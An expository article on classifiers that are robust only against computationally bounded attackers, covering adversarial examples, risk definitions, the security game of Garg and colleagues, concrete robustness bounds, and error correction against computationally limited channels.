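# Classifiers that are robust only against computationally bounded attackers

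## Adversarial examples and attackers with limited computing power

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gives it the wrong label. The alteration must stay within a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make, such as a number of flipped bits or a shift in brightness per pixel. Most research on provable defences aims to guarantee that no adversarial example exists within the budget. A weaker guarantee, modelled on cryptography, is that no attacker with realistic computing power can find one, even if some exist.

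Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixels of a photograph of a panda by 0.007 on the scale used by GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. This is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the change, but GoogLeNet labels the altered photograph a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the picture.

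Finding the right shifts took almost no work. The attack is a single formula:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, the number that training reduces, $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Computing the whole gradient takes one backward pass through the network, which every training step also requires. Each shift is tiny, but the effects of thousands of shifts on the loss add up, whereas those of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shifts of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 percent.

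### Natural risk and adversarial risk

Let $D$ be the distribution from which labelled inputs $(x, y)$ come, and let $h$ be the classifier. Its natural risk is the probability that it errs on a random input that nobody has touched:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(h) = \Pr_{(x,y) \leftarrow D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

Its adversarial risk, for a budget $b$, is the probability that some input within distance $b$ of the original gets a wrong label:

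$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_b(h) = \Pr_{(x,y) \leftarrow D}\,[\,\exists\, x' : d(x, x') \le b \ \text{and}\ h(x') \neq y\,]$$

The function $d$ measures distance. For bit strings, $d$ is usually Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2. When the budget is zero, the two risks are equal.

This formula compares the classifier's answer with the label of the original input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, argue for comparing it with the true label of the altered input instead. The two definitions can differ when a small change to the input changes its true label. For example, suppose the correct label of a bit string is whether it contains an odd number of ones. Flipping one bit changes this label, so a classifier that is always correct has adversarial risk 1 under the formula above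 and 0 under theirs. For photographs, the definitions agree when the allowed changes are too small to alter what a person sees.

### Two ways to be safe

A classifier can be safe on an input either because no adversarial example $x'$ lies within the perturbation budget or because one does but nobody can feasibly find it. The second case still adds to adversarial risk, which depends only on whether such an $x'$ exists.

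Certified defences attach to a decision a proof that every input within some distance gets the right label. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that this work assumes an unbounded attacker, one who finds an adversarial example whenever there is one. Adversarial risk is the probability that such an attacker succeeds. Computational risk is the same probability for efficient attackers, who have a realistic amount of computing power. The robustness gap is adversarial risk minus computational risk. If 60 percent of test images have an adversarial example within the allowed distance and the best efficient attack succeeds on 2 percent, the gap is 58 percentage points. For the simple MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, the gap is at most 0.1 percentage points, because a one-step attack succeeds 99.9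 percent of the time.

Cryptography relies on the second kind of safety nearly everywhere. Suppose a sender encrypts a message of one million bits with a 128-bit key. An eavesdropper can decrypt the result with each of the $2^{128}$ possible keys and keep the one output that reads as sensible text. Wrong keys will almost never produce sensible text, since all the keys together yield at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible messages. Exhaustive search therefore breaks this cipher and every other cipher whose key is much shorter than the message, but at a trillion keys per second the search takes about $10^{19}$ years. Each extra bit of key doubles the eavesdropper's work and adds almost nothing to the sender's. Key length is thus a security parameter, a number the defender can raise with little extra computation until attacks become infeasible. Garg and colleagues take this as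 their model and ask whether a classifier could have the same kind of protection.

### Terms from complexity theory and cryptography

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length $n$, it takes at most about $n^c$ steps for some fixed $c$. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps, which is 10,000 when $n$ is 100. Trying every $n$-bit key takes $2^n$ steps, which is more than $10^{30}$ for the same $n$. An attacker is efficient if it runs in polynomial time or, if it is a fixed circuit, has polynomial size.

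A probability is negligible if, for every fixed $c$, it falls below $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, the chance $2^{-n}$ of guessing an $n$-bit key is negligible. If an attacker instead has a non-negligible chance of $1/n^3$ per attempt, it can make $n^3$ attempts in polynomial time and will succeed more often than not.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Given its output on a random input, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that produces that output. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large primes. A laptop can multiply two 1,000-bit primes instantly, but nobody has published a feasible way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them, so cryptographers treat their existence as a minimal assumption.

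A digital signature is a tag on a message. The signer makes it with a secret signing key, and anyone can check it with a public verification key. For example, a phone may install only updates that carry the manufacturer's valid signature. An efficient attacker who has seen a signed message cannot produce a valid signature for a different message, except with negligible probability. An unbounded attacker can forge a signature by trying every possible tag until one passes the check.

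An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the reader can recover it after a limited number of changes. The simplest code writes each bit three times, 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and decodes by majority, so 010 is still decoded as 0. Better codes can correct changes to a constant fraction of their bits while lengthening the message only by a constant factor. Within that limit, even an attacker with unbounded computing power cannot prevent recovery, because the guarantee depends on the distance between codewords and not on the difficulty of any computation.

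### Hardness for the learner and hardness for the attacker

In the theory of adversarial examples, limited computing power can prevent the defender from learning a robust classifier, which leaves the classifier vulnerable, or prevent the attacker from finding an adversarial example, which protects it. Papers with similar titles deal with different cases.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, studied limits on the defender's computing power. They listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; the data suffice but the computation is intractable; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. To support the third, they constructed a task that is easy to learn if robustness is not required, and for which a modest amount of data contains enough information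 to identify a robust classifier. However, any algorithm that learns only from statistical averages over the data, as most practical methods do, needs exponentially many queries to find one. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, extended the conclusion to all polynomial-time learners, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

In that second result, the learner's problem is hard but the attacker's is easy. One coordinate of the input reveals the label, an efficiently trained classifier depends on that coordinate, and the attacker overwrites it. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) makes the same distinction between its own work and that of Bubeck and colleagues. A guarantee against computationally bounded attackers concerns only the difficulty of the attacker's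 problem, though one of the constructions described later uses tasks that are hard to learn robustly.

### How the question arose

In 2018 several groups proved that for certain distributions of inputs, every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues proved this for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, Fawzi and colleagues for Gaussian data, and Diochnos and colleagues for uniformly random bit strings. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) traced all three results to concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds half of the probability lies close to almost every point.

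Suppose the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, holds 1 percent of the probability. Concentration implies that at least half of the space lies near this region. Applying concentration again to that half implies that nearly all of the space lies near the error region. So an attacker can push a typical input into the error region with a small change.

For random strings of $n$ bits, the distances can be calculated explicitly. A Hamming ball, such as the set of all strings with at most $k$ ones, is the set of its size that the fewest strings can reach within a given number of bit flips. The number of ones in a random string has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$, so the 1 percent of strings with the fewest ones begin about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A string with the average number of ones can reach them with about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ flips. Diochnos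 and colleagues report the same figure for raising the error rate from 1 to 50 percent, and twice as many flips raise it to 99 percent. For $n$ = 10,000, these are 117 and 234 flips, and no other error region of the same size requires more.

How far such theorems apply to photographs is a separate matter. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in a cube, with every pixel between 0 and 1, and consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. They prove that a random member of the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

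$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U_c$ is the peak density of the class. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the budget in their own illustrations, the fraction is around $10^{-275}$, and the bound looks overwhelming. But $U_c$ can be larger still. A class that keeps each of 1,000 pixels within half of its range already has a peak density of at least $2^{1000}$, about $10^{301}$, and the bound is then empty. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the data distribution matters more than the dimension. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) supplies a partial converse: a robust classifier can exist only if the data put much of their probability into a small volume. Real images plausibly do. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the effect on actual datasets and found that concentration could not be the only cause of the vulnerability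 of existing classifiers.

These theorems all show that adversarial examples exist, and a cryptographer would naturally ask how much computation it takes to find them. Garg and colleagues credit this idea to August 2018 talks by Aleksander Madry, who works on robust training, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and to the paper by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that autumn.

The first theorem, by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, was discouraging. It covers product distributions, in which each coordinate of the input is drawn independently, and measures changes in Hamming distance. If the classifier has any constant error rate, say one in a thousand, a polynomial-time attacker can change on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates and cause an error almost every time. The attacker only needs to query the classifier and the correct labelling, and to draw fresh samples. The method adapts an attack on coin-tossing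 protocols, in which several parties jointly produce a random bit and a cheat biases it by altering a few contributions. The coordinates of the input correspond to the contributions, and a wrong label to the outcome the cheat wants. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extended the efficient attack to classifiers whose error rate shrinks with $n$, as long as it stays above $1/n^c$ for some fixed $c$. For these distributions, limiting the attacker's computing power gives a classifier little protection once the attacker may change somewhat more than $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates.

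However, independence is a strong condition. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend heavily on each other, and the theorem does not cover other distributions or measures of distance. In 2019, Garg and colleagues, including Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, worked outside the theorem's conditions and gave the first positive answer. They used digital signatures to build a classification task and a classifier with many adversarial examples, but any efficient attacker who found them would also have broken the signature scheme. The task is artificial, and they left open whether anything similar is possible for image classification.

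## Defining robustness as a security game

To prove anything about efficient attackers, Garg and colleagues first had to specify what the attacker knows, what it may change and when it has succeeded. They did this with a game between two algorithms, the format cryptographers use to define security. The challenger runs the system honestly, and the attacker tries to break it. The system is secure if every attacker in a given class wins with at most a stated probability.

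In the game for digital signatures, for example, the challenger signs any messages the attacker submits, and the attacker wins if it produces a valid signature on a message it never submitted.

### The game step by step

The game for classifiers concerns a family of tasks, one for each input length $n$. The number of training examples $m$ and the perturbation budget $b$ may depend on $n$.

1. The challenger draws $m$ labelled examples from the distribution $D$, runs the learning algorithm $L$ on them and obtains a classifier $h$.
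2. The challenger draws one fresh example $(x, y)$ from $D$ and sends both the input and its label to the attacker.
3. The attacker may submit inputs of its choice to $h$ and see the outputs, and it may draw more labelled examples from $D$. It then hands in an input $x'$.

The classifier may answer with a refusal, written $\star$, in place of a label. If the attacker hands in the original input, so that $x' = x$, it wins when $h(x) \neq y$. If it hands in a different input, it wins only when all of these hold:

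$$d(x, x') \le b, \qquad h(x') \neq y, \qquad h(x') \neq \star$$

Suppose the classifier is a spam filter, the challenge is a spam message of 10,000 bits, and the budget is 100 bits. An attacker who flips 60 bits wins if the filter labels the altered message legitimate, and loses if the filter labels it spam or abstains. An attacker who flips 130 bits exceeds the budget and loses regardless of the filter's output. If the filter already mislabels the original message as legitimate, the attacker wins by returning it unchanged.

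The attacker receives the label $y$ because a real attacker would know it. For example, someone who photographs a stop sign can see what it is. The attacker can also sample from $D$ because anyone can collect more photographs or spam.

For a class $\mathcal{A}$ of attackers, the risk of the learner is the winning probability of the best attacker in the class:

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{\mathcal{A}}(L) = \sup_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr[A \text{ wins}]$$

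The probability is taken over the training examples, the challenge and any random choices the algorithms make. If the class contains only the attacker that always returns $x$ unchanged, the risk is the natural risk. If it contains every attacker that stays within the budget $b$, the risk is the adversarial risk, modified to account for refusals. $\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}$ lies between the two and covers attackers that stay within the budget and are circuits of size at most $s$.

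A learner is computationally robust with risk at most $R(n)$ if, for every polynomial $s(n)$, there is a negligible function such that

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,s}(L) \le R(n) + \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The preprint of the paper omits the plus sign, which turns the right-hand side into a product. The intended expression must be the sum, which the proofs in the same text use. A classifier that errs on 1 percent of untouched inputs loses at least 1 percent of games, but for long inputs the product would be below 1 percent for any $R(n)$ up to 1.

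The term $R(n)$ has no exact counterpart in most of cryptography. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that the usual bound is one half plus a negligible term when the attacker could win by guessing a bit, and a negligible term alone when it has to achieve something specific, such as a forgery. The rules of those games determine the base rate, whereas $R(n)$ depends on how good the classifier is. A careless choice of $R(n)$ makes the definition trivial, because every learner is computationally robust with risk at most $R(n)$ if $R(n)$ is its own adversarial risk. The lowest possible value is the natural risk, and efficient attackers gain nothing against a classifier that attains it beyond the errors it makes anyway.

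A learner's risk is an average over training runs. A learner that produces a classifier that loses every game in 2 percent of runs, and a perfect classifier in the rest, therefore has the same 2 percent risk as a learner whose classifiers all lose 2 percent of games. Garg and colleagues mention a variant that separates these cases. It requires that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner output a classifier whose computational risk is at most $\varepsilon$.

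The challenge is also random, whereas a real attacker can often choose where to start. A spammer, for example, does not care which message gets through. If a classifier has a computational risk of 1 percent, an attacker who can try 300 independent starting points may have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### What the guarantee covers

A certificate for an input $x$ covers every $x'$ within the budget. Computational robustness covers every efficient attacker, including those that nobody has invented yet. Empirical testing covers the attacks that the tester ran, say $A_1, \dots, A_k$. These give an order:

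$$\max_{i \le k} \Pr[A_i \text{ wins}] \;\le\; \text{computational risk} \;\le\; \text{adversarial risk}$$

The left-hand inequality assumes that the listed attacks are themselves efficient, as attacks that someone has run usually are.

Suppose a certification method succeeds on 40 percent of test images, and the best known attack succeeds on 25 percent. The adversarial risk is then at most 60 percent, and the computational risk is between 25 and 60 percent. Better attacks can raise the lower bound, and better certificates can reduce the upper bound. But if adversarial examples exist for 60 percent of the images, no certificate can reduce the upper bound further. To show that the computational risk is still close to 25 percent, the defender needs an argument about all efficient algorithms, and the only known way to make one is to assume that some problem is hard.

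In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) define robustness and its failure separately. A classifier is robust if, for more than 99 percent of random inputs, it labels every nearby input correctly. Robust classification is infeasible if a single efficient attacker reduces every efficient classifier to guessing. They considered a weaker notion of failure, which requires only that misclassified inputs exist nearby, but rejected it because examples that nobody can find do no harm. A classifier that is only computationally robust meets neither definition, because it mislabels some nearby inputs but no efficient attacker defeats it.

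### Refusals

If an attacker could win only by causing a wrong label, a classifier that refuses every input would have an adversarial risk of zero. The rules therefore count a refusal on an untouched input ($x' = x$) as an error, so the attacker always beats this classifier by leaving the input unchanged. A classifier that refuses 30 percent of natural inputs likewise has a risk of at least 30 percent. Garg and colleagues note that without this rule, the risk under attack could be lower than the risk without an attack.

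The rules are more lenient about refusals on altered inputs. A classifier that answers correctly on natural inputs and refuses whenever even one bit has changed has zero risk in the game. However, an attacker who wants to stop it from answering can always do so by flipping one bit, and accidental corruption from a scratched lens or a faulty cable can also make it refuse.

Whether this matters depends on whom a refusal harms. A spammer gains nothing when a mail server refuses a tampered message, but an attacker who makes a car's vision system refuse to read a stop sign may have achieved its goal. Garg and colleagues give traffic signs as a case in which the classifier has to output a label. A stricter game would drop the condition $h(x') \neq \star$, so that a forced refusal counts as a win for the attacker and refusing never helps the defender. A compromise would be to bound the probability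 of a wrong label and the probability of a forced refusal separately. Partly for this reason, the signature constructions come in one version with refusals and one without.

### What the attacker can see

By default, the attacker in this game has black-box access, which means it can only query $h$. An attacker with white-box access also has the classifier's code and parameters.

Whether a classifier is secure can depend on what access the game gives the attacker. Suppose a classifier contains a secret 128-bit key and accepts an input only if it carries the correct tag for that key. An attacker who can only submit inputs has a negligible chance of guessing the tag for an altered one, but an attacker who obtains the classifier's file can read the key and compute a valid tag for any input. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the classifier needs only the public verification key.

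Garg and colleagues note that the game extends to white-box access as long as the classifier and the sampler have polynomial size. White-box access is the safer assumption for many deployed models, since developers publish the weights of some models and thieves may copy those of others. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) defines attacks on whole batches of inputs. It gives the attacker the model and the rule for flagging suspicious inputs, and the defender keeps secret only a string that the rule uses.

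Black-box access still gives an attacker considerable power, because the game allows any polynomial number of queries. A defence that relies on cutting off a user after a few thousand attempts therefore needs a different definition that explicitly limits the number of queries.

### Whose label counts

The attacker wins here if $h(x')$ differs from $y$, the label of the original input. Researchers have used at least three other conditions, and a few cases with a handwritten digit show how they differ. Let $c$ be the true labelling, and suppose the original image shows a 1. Diochnos and colleagues call the three conditions in the middle columns of the table corrupted instance, error region and prediction change. The condition in the last column comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), which counts a change to the input as adversarial only if it changes the prediction but not the label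 given by a reference classifier, such as a person.

| What happens | $h(x') \neq c(x)$ | $h(x') \neq c(x')$ | $h(x') \neq h(x)$ | Prediction changes, true label does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image still shows a 1; classifier's answer goes from 1 to 4 | win | win | win | win |
| A pen stroke turns the 1 into a 7; the answer goes from 1 to 7 | win | no | win | no |
| A pen stroke turns the 1 into a 7; the answer stays 1 | no | win | no | no |
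| Image still shows a 1; the answer was 7 and stays 7 | win | win | no | no |

In the second row, the game of Garg and colleagues penalises a classifier for labelling the altered image correctly, and in the third it rewards a classifier for missing a real change. Neither case can arise if the budget is too small to turn one digit into another. The two conditions that require the prediction to change then agree with the other two whenever the classifier was right about the original input. On artificial tasks the conditions can disagree completely, even for single-bit inputs, so a theorem about such a task holds only for the condition used in its statement.

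If the true label of $x'$ decides the game, the attacker also needs a way to learn it. Garg and colleagues suggest giving the attacker free access to the true labelling $c$. But $c$ may be infeasible to compute, in which case an attacker that counts as efficient gets help that no real attacker could. This problem doesn't arise when people can label the pictures by looking at them.

### Which changes are small

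Garg and colleagues measure changes by Hamming distance, which is a poor measure of how different two image files look to people. An 8-bit file stores the brightness 127 as 01111111 and 128 as 10000000, so the smallest possible change in brightness can flip all eight bits. Flipping only the leading bit, however, changes the brightness by half the scale.

The number of altered colour values is a poor measure of how much an image has changed to a human viewer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel can change nearly all of them, yet hardly anyone would notice. A black square of 20 by 20 pixels changes at most 1,200 values, less than 1 percent, but can hide the part of the image that matters. A classifier could be provably secure against changes to 5 percent of the values and still fail against an attacker who shifts the image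 or saves it in another format.

The definition works with any distance and can be generalised further. In *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to attacks, the defender knows an attack space, which is a rule that assigns to each input the set of altered inputs the attacker may submit. Such a set could include shifts, rotations and changes of lighting. The challenger must still be able to check whether $x'$ belongs to the set. A program can do this for shifts and rotations, but if the set is "any image that a person cannot tell from the original", the challenger needs a person, which makes each round of the game slow and expensive.

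Certified defences have the same weakness. Garg and colleagues point out that changes larger than the certificates cover can still fool the classifier while the image looks the same to a person. Limiting the attacker to efficient computation does not close this gap, because an attack outside the allowed set may take little computation.

### How to demonstrate a break

In 2003, the cryptographer Naor proposed calling a security claim falsifiable if anyone who can break it can also efficiently prove that they can. Computational robustness has this property when the challenger is efficient, which requires that both running the learner and sampling from $D$ take polynomial time. The attacker can then prove the break by playing the game many times in front of a referee.

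Suppose a company claims a computational risk of at most 2 percent, but an attacker can win 10 percent of rounds. Over 1,000 independent rounds, the attacker will win about 100. If the claim were true, the attacker would win at most about 20, and the chance of 100 or more wins would be below $10^{-36}$. If the attacker's win rate exceeds the claimed risk by a smaller amount $\delta$, showing this takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ rounds, which is still polynomial in $n$ when $\delta$ is at least $1/n^c$ for some fixed $c$.

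The game needs some adjustments for a large image model. Each round begins with a new training run, which would be too expensive to repeat 1,000 times. The definition also applies to a fixed classifier, so the referee can keep one trained classifier and draw only new challenges. There is also no exact sampler for real photographs. Garg and colleagues propose either drawing a label and having a generative model produce an image for it, or using a large enough pool of independently collected data. With a generative model, the robustness claim applies to that model's images and may not hold for photographs.

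The winning condition also affects how easily the challenger can tell whether the attacker won. The challenger drew $y$ itself, so it can immediately check whether $h(x') \neq y$. Comparing $h(x')$ with the true label of $x'$ requires someone to determine that label first. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) prefers the original label for this reason, arguing that the other condition is typically not measurable because altered inputs come without labels.

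A successful attack refutes a claim of computational robustness, but failed attacks do not prove it, because a better algorithm may exist. A positive robustness gap is even harder to establish. The defender must also show that adversarial examples exist, but producing them with an efficient method that an attacker could also use would refute the claim that they are infeasible to find. In a system based on digital signatures, the defender can produce some with the secret signing key. An ordinary image classifier has no such key, so the defender would need a proof that they exist, or a search that takes too much computation to count as an efficient attack.

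### Why polynomial time says nothing about one model

The definition is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as $n$ grows. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) sets out the general scheme, in which one security parameter determines both how long the attacker may run and how small its chance of success must be. A deployed image classifier has one input size and no family of larger versions, so neither the limit on running time nor the limit on the chance of success is meaningful for it.

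If "efficient" means polynomial running time, even exhaustive search counts as efficient for a single image size. Suppose the attacker may raise or lower each of the 150,528 colour values by one step, or leave it alone. There are then $3^{150{,}528}$ possible images, about $10^{71{,}820}$. No computer could try them all, but an algorithm that did would take a fixed number of steps on every input of this size, so its running time is constant and therefore polynomial.

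The negligible term has a similar problem. A function that equals 1 for all $n$ up to a billion and $2^{-n}$ afterwards is negligible, so a classifier could still belong to a computationally robust family even if an attack wins every game against it today. Strictly speaking, only an attack that keeps winning as $n$ grows can refute an asymptotic claim.

For one model, the definition must use numbers. A classifier $h$ is $(t, e)$-robust at budget $b$ if no attacker with $t$ operations wins with probability above $e$:

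$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,t}(h) \le e$$

Garg and colleagues allow for concrete bounds of this kind and call the choice between the two forms a matter of style. That is fair for their theorems, which concern families of tasks, but for a classifier that a company has already built, only a concrete bound can be tested.

Whether the guarantee is useful depends on $t$. A thousand chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second would take two weeks to perform $2^{80}$ operations and about ten trillion years to perform $2^{128}$. The count should include both the work on each input and any preparation, such as training a copy of the classifier to practise on. An attack that takes a month to develop and a second to apply averages only a few seconds per use if it is used a million times.

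*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) offers a measure of this type for programs that play the board game Go. It defines a program's training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats it at a given rate, with a separate limit on the opponent's computation per move. In practice, researchers can establish only upper bounds, because they cannot try every way of training an opponent. If an attack that uses $10^{20}$ operations succeeds, the robustness is at most $10^{20}$, and the true figure may be far lower. Robustness at a 50 percent win rate also cannot exceed the computation used to train the program, because an attacker can repeat that training and let the copy play, which wins half the games. This limit has no obvious equivalent for classifiers.

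If a system uses a single signing key forever, the concrete claim that no attacker with $t$ operations wins is literally false. Some short program contains the key and forges signatures instantly, even though nobody knows which program it is. To avoid this problem, the game can have the challenger draw the key at random after the attacker's program is final. Garg and colleagues do this by drawing fresh keys for every input. A trained image classifier may contain nothing comparable to redraw, except the random choices made in training.

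### What a claim about a real classifier must state

A provable-security claim needs eight ingredients. Signature schemes have all of them, which makes them a useful standard of comparison.

| Ingredient | Signature scheme | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | None needed, since the attacker chooses the messages | The source of the photographs, or a pool of data that represents it |
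| Allowed changes | Any message the signer has not signed | A distance and a budget, or another set that the challenger can check |
| Access | The verification key, and signatures on messages of the attacker's choice | Queries only, or also the weights and training data |
| Attacker's resources | A number of operations and of signed messages | A number of operations, for preparation and per input, and a number of queries |
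| Success threshold | A probability close to zero | A probability no lower than the natural risk |
| Named assumption | For example, that factoring large numbers is infeasible | Unknown |
| Reduction | A method that turns any forger into a factoring algorithm | Unknown |
| Security parameter | Key length | Unknown |

A defender can supply the first five for any classifier by writing them down. They turn "our model is robust" into a claim that someone could refute, but only the assumption and the reduction give a reason to believe it. A reduction is an explicit procedure that uses any successful attacker as a component to solve a problem that experts have long tried and failed to solve. Suppose the best algorithm for this problem needs $2^{100}$ operations, and the reduction turns an attacker that uses $t$ operations into a solver that uses about $1{,}000\,t$. Since 1,000 is roughly $2^{10}$,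 every successful attacker needs at least about $2^{90}$ operations. If the reduction instead multiplied the number of operations by $2^{60}$, the bound would be only $2^{40}$, which the thousand chips above exceed in a millisecond.

Without a reduction, we can only assume that the classifier itself is hard to attack. Ciphers in daily use rest on similar direct assumptions, but cryptographers have spent decades trying to break the leading ciphers. A newly trained network has had no such scrutiny, and the next training run produces a different network.

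A higher image resolution does not necessarily make attacks harder, although resolution is the obvious candidate for a classifier's security parameter. It does not when the input's $n$ coordinates are independent. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that an efficient attacker then needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ coordinates, a share of the input that shrinks as $n$ grows.

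## Error correction against computationally limited channels

Coding theorists have studied computationally bounded adversaries since 1994. A sender encodes a message, a channel alters part of the codeword, and a receiver tries to recover the message. If the channel is limited to efficient computation, the receiver can provably recover the message from more changes than any code can tolerate against a computationally unbounded channel.

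The rate $R$ of a code is the length of the message divided by the length $n$ of the codeword, so writing every bit three times gives a rate of 1/3. The error rate is the fraction of the codeword's symbols that the channel may change, which is the perturbation budget divided by $n$.

### Why unique decoding stops at half the distance

The minimum distance $d$ of a code is the smallest number of positions in which two of its codewords differ. If the channel changes fewer than $d/2$ symbols, the transmitted codeword is still the closest one to the received word, so the receiver can recover it by choosing the closest codeword.

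The guarantee fails at $d/2$ changes. Suppose 00000000 and 00001111 are both codewords. The word 00000011 is two changes away from each, so the channel can produce it whichever one the sender transmitted. Any answer the receiver gives is wrong in at least one of these cases, however much computing power the receiver has.

For binary codes this limit is severe, because large sets of bit strings cannot all lie far apart. At any one position, at most about half of all pairs of codewords can differ, which happens when half the codewords have a 0 there and half have a 1. The average distance between codewords is therefore at most slightly above $n/2$. By the Plotkin bound, an exact version of this argument, any set of $2n+1$ binary strings of length $n$ contains two that differ in fewer than $n/2$ positions. A code of length 1,000 and rate 0.1 has $2^{100}$ codewords, far more than the 2,001 needed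 for the bound to apply. A binary code whose rate stays above some positive constant as $n$ grows cannot guarantee recovery once the channel may change a quarter of the bits.

With a larger alphabet, such as bytes, codewords can differ almost everywhere, and the limit on their distance is the Singleton bound. If each symbol has $q$ possible values, there are $q^k$ messages of $k$ symbols but only $q^{k-1}$ ways to fill the first $k-1$ positions of a codeword. At least two codewords must therefore agree on all of those positions, so they differ in at most $n-k+1$ positions. Half that distance is about $(1-R)/2$ of the symbols, or 37.5 percent at $R = 1/4$.

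Random errors are much easier to correct. If the channel flips each bit independently with probability $p$ below one half, codes exist at every rate up to

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

a limit known as the Shannon capacity. At $p = 1/4$ it is about 0.188, whereas against an unbounded adversary the achievable rate has fallen to zero. Random flips do far less damage because they almost never lead towards another codeword.

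### Lipton's polynomial-time channel

Lipton (1994), in *A new approach to information theory*, proposed a channel between these two extremes. It may change the message maliciously, up to the permitted error rate, but it must compute its changes in polynomial time. In a blog post, *Worst Case Complexity* (2009), Lipton called the unbounded channel a "genius", the random one "dumb" and the new one "reasonable". He argued that real noise comes from physical effects such as sunspots and reflected signals, so the unbounded channel is the wrong model for it.

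In Lipton's scheme, the sender and receiver share a secret random permutation $\pi$ and a secret random string $\Delta$. The sender encodes the message $M$ with a code $E$ designed for random errors, shuffles the bits and masks them:

$$Y = \pi(E(M)) \oplus \Delta$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding bits without carrying, so each 1 in $\Delta$ flips a bit. If the channel flips the bits marked by a pattern $N$, the receiver removes the mask, reverses the shuffle and obtains $E(M) \oplus \pi^{-1}(N)$. To the channel, $Y$ looks like a random string, and the channel learns nothing about $\pi$ from it. Reversing the shuffle therefore puts the errors in random places, however the channel chose them.

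*What can cryptography do for coding theory?* (Smith, 2009) gives the key length as $\log_2(n!) + n$ bits, which is about 9,500 bits for a single codeword of length 1,000. A pseudorandom generator shortens this long key by stretching a small secret seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one.

The limit on the channel's computing power matters only for this last step. Micali, Peikert and colleagues pointed out in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (2005) that such schemes also work against an unbounded channel if the parties share enough true randomness. The computational assumption let the parties share less key material but did not make more errors correctable. The parties also had to use a fresh part of the key for each message and stay synchronised, so one lost message could make later ones unreadable.

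### Filtering a decoded list with signatures

Micali and colleagues removed the shared secret by combining digital signatures with list decoding. A list decoder returns every message whose codeword lies within a given distance of the received word. When that distance exceeds half the code's minimum distance, the list may contain several messages, but for suitable codes it stays short well past that point. The sender's message is certain to be on the list, and the receiver has to identify it.

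1. The sender generates a signing key and publishes the matching verification key.
2. To send a message $m$, the sender appends the current value $t$ of a counter and signs the pair, which gives a signature $\sigma$.
3. The sender encodes $m$, $t$ and $\sigma$ together with a list-decodable code, transmits the codeword and increases the counter by one.
4. The channel, which knows the verification key and has seen all earlier codewords, changes symbols up to the permitted error rate.
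5. The receiver list-decodes what arrives, discards every candidate with an invalid signature, and outputs the remaining message with the highest counter.

Suppose the list contains five candidates. Three have invalid signatures, one has a valid signature and counter 12, and one has a valid signature and counter 17. The receiver outputs the candidate with counter 17. The candidate with counter 12 is an old message, and the channel has steered the received word towards it. Its signature is genuine, so the receiver can rule it out only by its counter.

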